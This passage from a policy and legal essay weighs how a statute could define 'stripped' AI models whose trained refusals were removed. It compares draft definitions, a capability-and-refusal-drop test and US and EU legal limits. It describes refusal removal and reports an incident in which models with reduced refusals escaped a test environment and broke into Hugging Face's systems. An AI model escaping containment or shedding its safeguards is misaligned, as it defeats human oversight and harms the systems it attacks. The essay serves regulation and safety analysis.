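| Small stripped model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on supplier | Yes | No |
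| Stripped GLM-5.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Stripped GLM-5.3 behind filters | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The provenance draft misses the base model because nobody has removed anything from it. The behavioural draft usually covers it, since a base model often refuses fewer than half of dangerous requests, but the Olmo result shows how easily the verdict could change with the format of the questions. A model can also refuse for the wrong reason. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused every harmful prompt in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but its Hausa was too poor to be of much use to anyone. 96.2 percent of those refusals were of low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless prompts.

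The two drafts closest to everyday speech cover R1 1776, because its maker calls it uncensored and deliberately removed trained refusals. A statute with either wording could therefore restrict a model for discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. The purpose draft could do the same in China, where producing some of the model's answers may be illegal. Limiting the provenance draft to refusals about hacking and weapons would solve the problem.

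The medical assistant and the small stripped model may refuse equally rarely, but the provenance draft covers only the stripped one because its maker stripped it deliberately. That distinction makes sense for punishment but less sense for safety, since a user can get dangerous help from either one, as far as the models' limited abilities allow.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's numbers look like those of a stripped model. OpenAI deliberately reduced the model's refusals, and it completes almost every advanced hacking request. The important difference is who can use it. Only the tamper-resistance draft takes access into account, and its only test is whether the weights are public.

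The filtered service passes the behavioural test because the draft applies to the model "as supplied to users". *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, separately counts the requests that a system blocks and those that a model declines in its own output. The same count for this service would show that the filters made all the refusals. Filters still provide some protection. In the developer's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that model gave unsafe answers about 10 percent of the time with outside controls and over 20 percent of the time without them.

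The tamper-resistance draft covers all five models with public weights. It would also cover almost every ordinary open-weight model, because no published method of refusal training has withstood a determined attack. The draft therefore does little to distinguish stripped models from ordinary ones.

A legislator concerned about hacking and weapons would probably want to cover the stripped GLM-5.3, with or without filters, and exclude the other five models. The capability draft comes closest, since its only error among the seven is covering GPT-5.6-Cyber. However, it would also cover the unmodified GLM-5.3 and every leading closed model, so it cannot define a stripped model by itself.

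### A combined definition

A narrower rule could forbid supplying a model to the public if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Its weights, tested without outside filters, score above a published threshold for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons.
2. In the same field, its refusal rate for dangerous requests is at least 30 percentage points lower than that of the registered reference model from which it descends.

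The ban would apply to downloads and hosted services. It would exempt supply to authorised researchers who keep the model secure, and to other users if the supplier has checked their identity and work and monitors their use.

The threshold should describe something an examiner can observe, as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking does. GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach that level, can with the right tools find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A legal threshold that high would probably not cover GLM-5.3, and even GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only the lower "High" level. A regulator could instead set the threshold at completing a specified simulated attack on a company network in at least 10 of 100 attempts.

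The 30-point margin is meant to exclude luck and minor changes. Suppose the original model and the modified copy would each refuse 90 percent of all test questions, and an examiner asks each a separate random sample of 300. The copy's measured refusal rate would be at least five points lower by chance in about 2 percent of tests, but a 30-point gap would almost never happen. The copy must be compared with the registered original, not the version immediately before it. Otherwise somebody could lower the refusal rate from 90 to 15 percent in three steps of 25 points without any step reaching the 30-point margin.

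| Model | Above the threshold? | Large fall in refusals? | Supplied to the public? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | Yes | No |
| R1 1776 | Probably not | Probably not, in these fields | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes | Yes | No, vetted users only | No |
| Medical assistant | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small stripped model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stripped GLM-5.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
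| Stripped GLM-5.3 behind filters | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that GLM-5.3 crosses the chosen hacking threshold, which is plausible given Anthropic's assessment of it.

Filters can fail, and somebody could steal the weights, so it makes sense to cover the filtered service, though this may seem harsh if the filters work. The company could use the original GLM-5.3 for office work, or, if its customers really need a model that refuses less, check them and use the exemption.

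### What the combined definition still misses

A definition written to fit seven models should classify them correctly, so harder cases are a better test. The most serious gap is that it misses a highly capable base model that was never trained to refuse. However willingly that model helps with an attack, its refusal rate hasn't dropped. The definition also misses a finished model with weak refusals, such as Kimi K3. If the original refuses only 25 percent of dangerous requests, its refusal rate can't fall by 30 points. Someone could also train a new model on a stripped model's answers and register it as an original. Closing these gaps would require a minimum standard for original models, much as emissions law requires cars to have working controls and also forbids removing them.

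The definition is designed to exclude small stripped models, so it would do nothing about abuse stories or harassment. It also doesn't cover private use, so a person who strips a capable model and never shares it would not break the rule.

The definition does not mention intent, so it would cover a highly capable model that lost its refusals by accident. Ordering the supplier to withdraw such a model seems right, but fining a company that did not know about the problem would be unfair. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning. The regulator could therefore give the supplier a short time to repair the model and penalize only suppliers that knew about the problem and did nothing.

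The exemption for vetted users needs checks as well as a promise of good behaviour. OpenAI combines identity checks with monitoring, limits on permitted use and signed declarations, and since September 2026 it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. For vetted users of an earlier model, it continued to block requests for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, went first to a limited number of customers under stricter identity checks and more monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. A statute could require similar checks without copying OpenAI's whole system, which a small supplier might be unable to afford.

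Research can also be unsafe. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During an internal hacking test, models with reduced refusals escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. An exemption for researchers should therefore depend on whether they contain the model and report escapes, as well as on their intentions.

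### The evidence a regulator would need

To apply the combined definition, a regulator would need:

- the model itself, as downloadable weights or through access that bypasses the supplier's filters
- proof of which registered original it descends from
- capability and refusal scores for both versions
- records of who received it and what checks the supplier made.

Descent from a particular original model may be the hardest part to prove. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, began with about 2,700 models on Hugging Face whose tags linked them to four small originals. Keyword filtering reduced these to about 1,300, and a language model then checked what their pages disclosed about task, method, data and safety. The main tests used 14 models from two families, favouring those with public weights and a known history. The researchers could choose well-documented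 models, but a regulator often could not. Their search would also have missed any model without a tag. A supplier who conceals the original might also know how to mislead an audit.

The examiner must test the version that people use. Rager and colleagues found ten groups of political topics that a compressed copy of the smaller R1 1776 refused and the full-precision copy did not. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Compression brought back refusals that the company thought it had removed, but it might weaken refusals in another model, so a score for one file is poor evidence about a copy in another format.

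Repeating the tests would also help, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) links fine-tuning to less consistent results and weaker safeguards. The examiner should include harmless questions to identify models that refuse because they can't do the task, as in the Hausa experiment.

A model can refuse less often without becoming less safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method for training models to help as much as safety limits allow, instead of refusing whenever a request looks suspicious. A model trained this way may answer a question about a dangerous chemical with general safety advice. An examiner who counted only flat refusals could wrongly conclude that the model had lost a safeguard. This is another reason to count a response as compliance only if it gives real help with the dangerous task.

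### Fair notice

American courts can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it gives police and prosecutors too much discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had disagreed for years about what that phrase covered. A ban on "uncensored" models, or on models that give criminals "meaningful help", would be open to the same challenge.

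A purpose test may be easier to defend. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It said that rules for businesses may be less precise than criminal laws, and that requiring knowledge can make a law less vague. It also called for a stricter standard where a law threatens free speech, which could matter for AI models.

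Numbers make the combined definition clearer, but only if suppliers can find out their models' scores. If the test questions are secret, suppliers can't run the official test themselves. One solution is to let them submit a model and receive a binding ruling within a fixed time. Suppliers who had not asked for a ruling could face criminal penalties only after the regulator had told them that their model was covered. Nobody would then go to prison for misjudging a 30-point margin, but some dangerous models would stay online until the regulator found them.

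### Code as speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the panel's decision is not binding precedent.

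Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The appeals court in the *2600* case went further a year later. It accepted that the DVD decryption program was speech but upheld the ban on publishing it, because the ban was aimed at the program's function and not at its ideas.

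None of these courts considered model weights. A publisher could argue that weights, like source code, communicate information to researchers who study them. The government could answer that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn the developer's ideas, and that people download weights mainly to run the model. The government's argument seems stronger for the weights than for a model's answers, since people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it.

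If a court applied the *2600* reasoning, the government would have to show that the law served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The combined definition has a reasonable chance of meeting that standard because it concerns practical help with attacks and covers only capable models. A rule that covered R1 1776 for its political answers would face a much stricter test and would probably fail it.

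A licensing system would have further problems. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the licensing rules before it gave officials too much discretion and gave applicants no firm deadline or adequate access to a court. A system that required approval before anyone released a modified model should therefore have public criteria, a short deadline and prompt judicial review. Penalties for releasing a model after a clear warning would be easier to defend than a general duty to ask permission.

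### Proportionality in Europe

EU law sets similar limits. Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows people to be convicted only of acts that were crimes in law when they were committed, and the EU's Court of Justice expects offences to be clearly defined. The Charter also protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Article 52 allows a law to limit those rights only where necessary and proportionate. A court usually asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

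In its 2014 judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court annulled a directive requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, partly because the directive did not distinguish people with some link to serious crime from people with none. A ban on every stripped model would have a similar weakness, because it would treat a small model for writing fiction like one that could attack a company network.

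Mishcon de Reya argues that a test based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on whether a model is open, because regulators considering liability generally focus on foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm. The firm also says a broad ban would disrupt lawful work such as authorised security testing. Commercial services often refuse to help with this testing, even when the tester has written permission, and the firm considers running open weights locally the only reliable way to do it. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber less than two weeks later, so some testers now have an alternative. It does not help lawyers or investigators whose data may not leave the building. An exemption for them would have to allow vetted users to hold the weights.

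Suitability could be the hardest point to prove. If copies of a banned model remain on foreign sites, its publisher will argue that the ban restricts lawful users without stopping criminals. The government does not have to show that the ban stops everyone, but it would need evidence that making a model less convenient to obtain reduces misuse, and there is little so far.

### Whether existing crimes are enough

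Some people would punish only harmful acts instead of trying to define a type of model. Breaking into a computer, making a biological weapon and harassing a colleague are already crimes in most countries, whatever software the offender uses. Laws against those acts don't need a refusal rate or reference model, don't restrict researchers and novelists, and don't go out of date when somebody invents a new way to modify a model. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found were not explicitly malicious, which supports focusing on the minority of users who do harm.

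Existing law can also apply to some suppliers. A person who gives a criminal a stripped model in order to help with a particular attack may be guilty as an accomplice. Federal law also forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the information for a violent crime.

The difficult case is a supplier who knows that some users will be criminals but not which ones. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul by failing to keep Islamic State off their services. The companies' general knowledge that terrorists were among their billions of users was not enough. That was a civil case about platforms, and a court might take a harsher view of a company that sells models without refusals. But someone who publishes a stripped model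 for everyone has an even weaker connection to any particular user than the platforms had.

The other problem is that prosecution comes after the harm. Prosecuting a hacker can compensate some victims and deter other hackers, but prosecuting someone for releasing a dangerous virus would do little for the people it had infected. The offender may also be dead, abroad or impossible to identify. Criminal law already addresses some dangers like this before anyone is hurt, for example by restricting who may possess certain pathogens and explosives.

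The argument for relying on existing crimes is therefore convincing for most uncensored models, including those used for erotic fiction, and fairly convincing for harassment and ordinary fraud. It is much less convincing for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon or let one person attack many networks at once. A definition for those few models would also be useful outside criminal law, because a hosting site or cloud company can't be required to refuse them until someone specifies which models they are.
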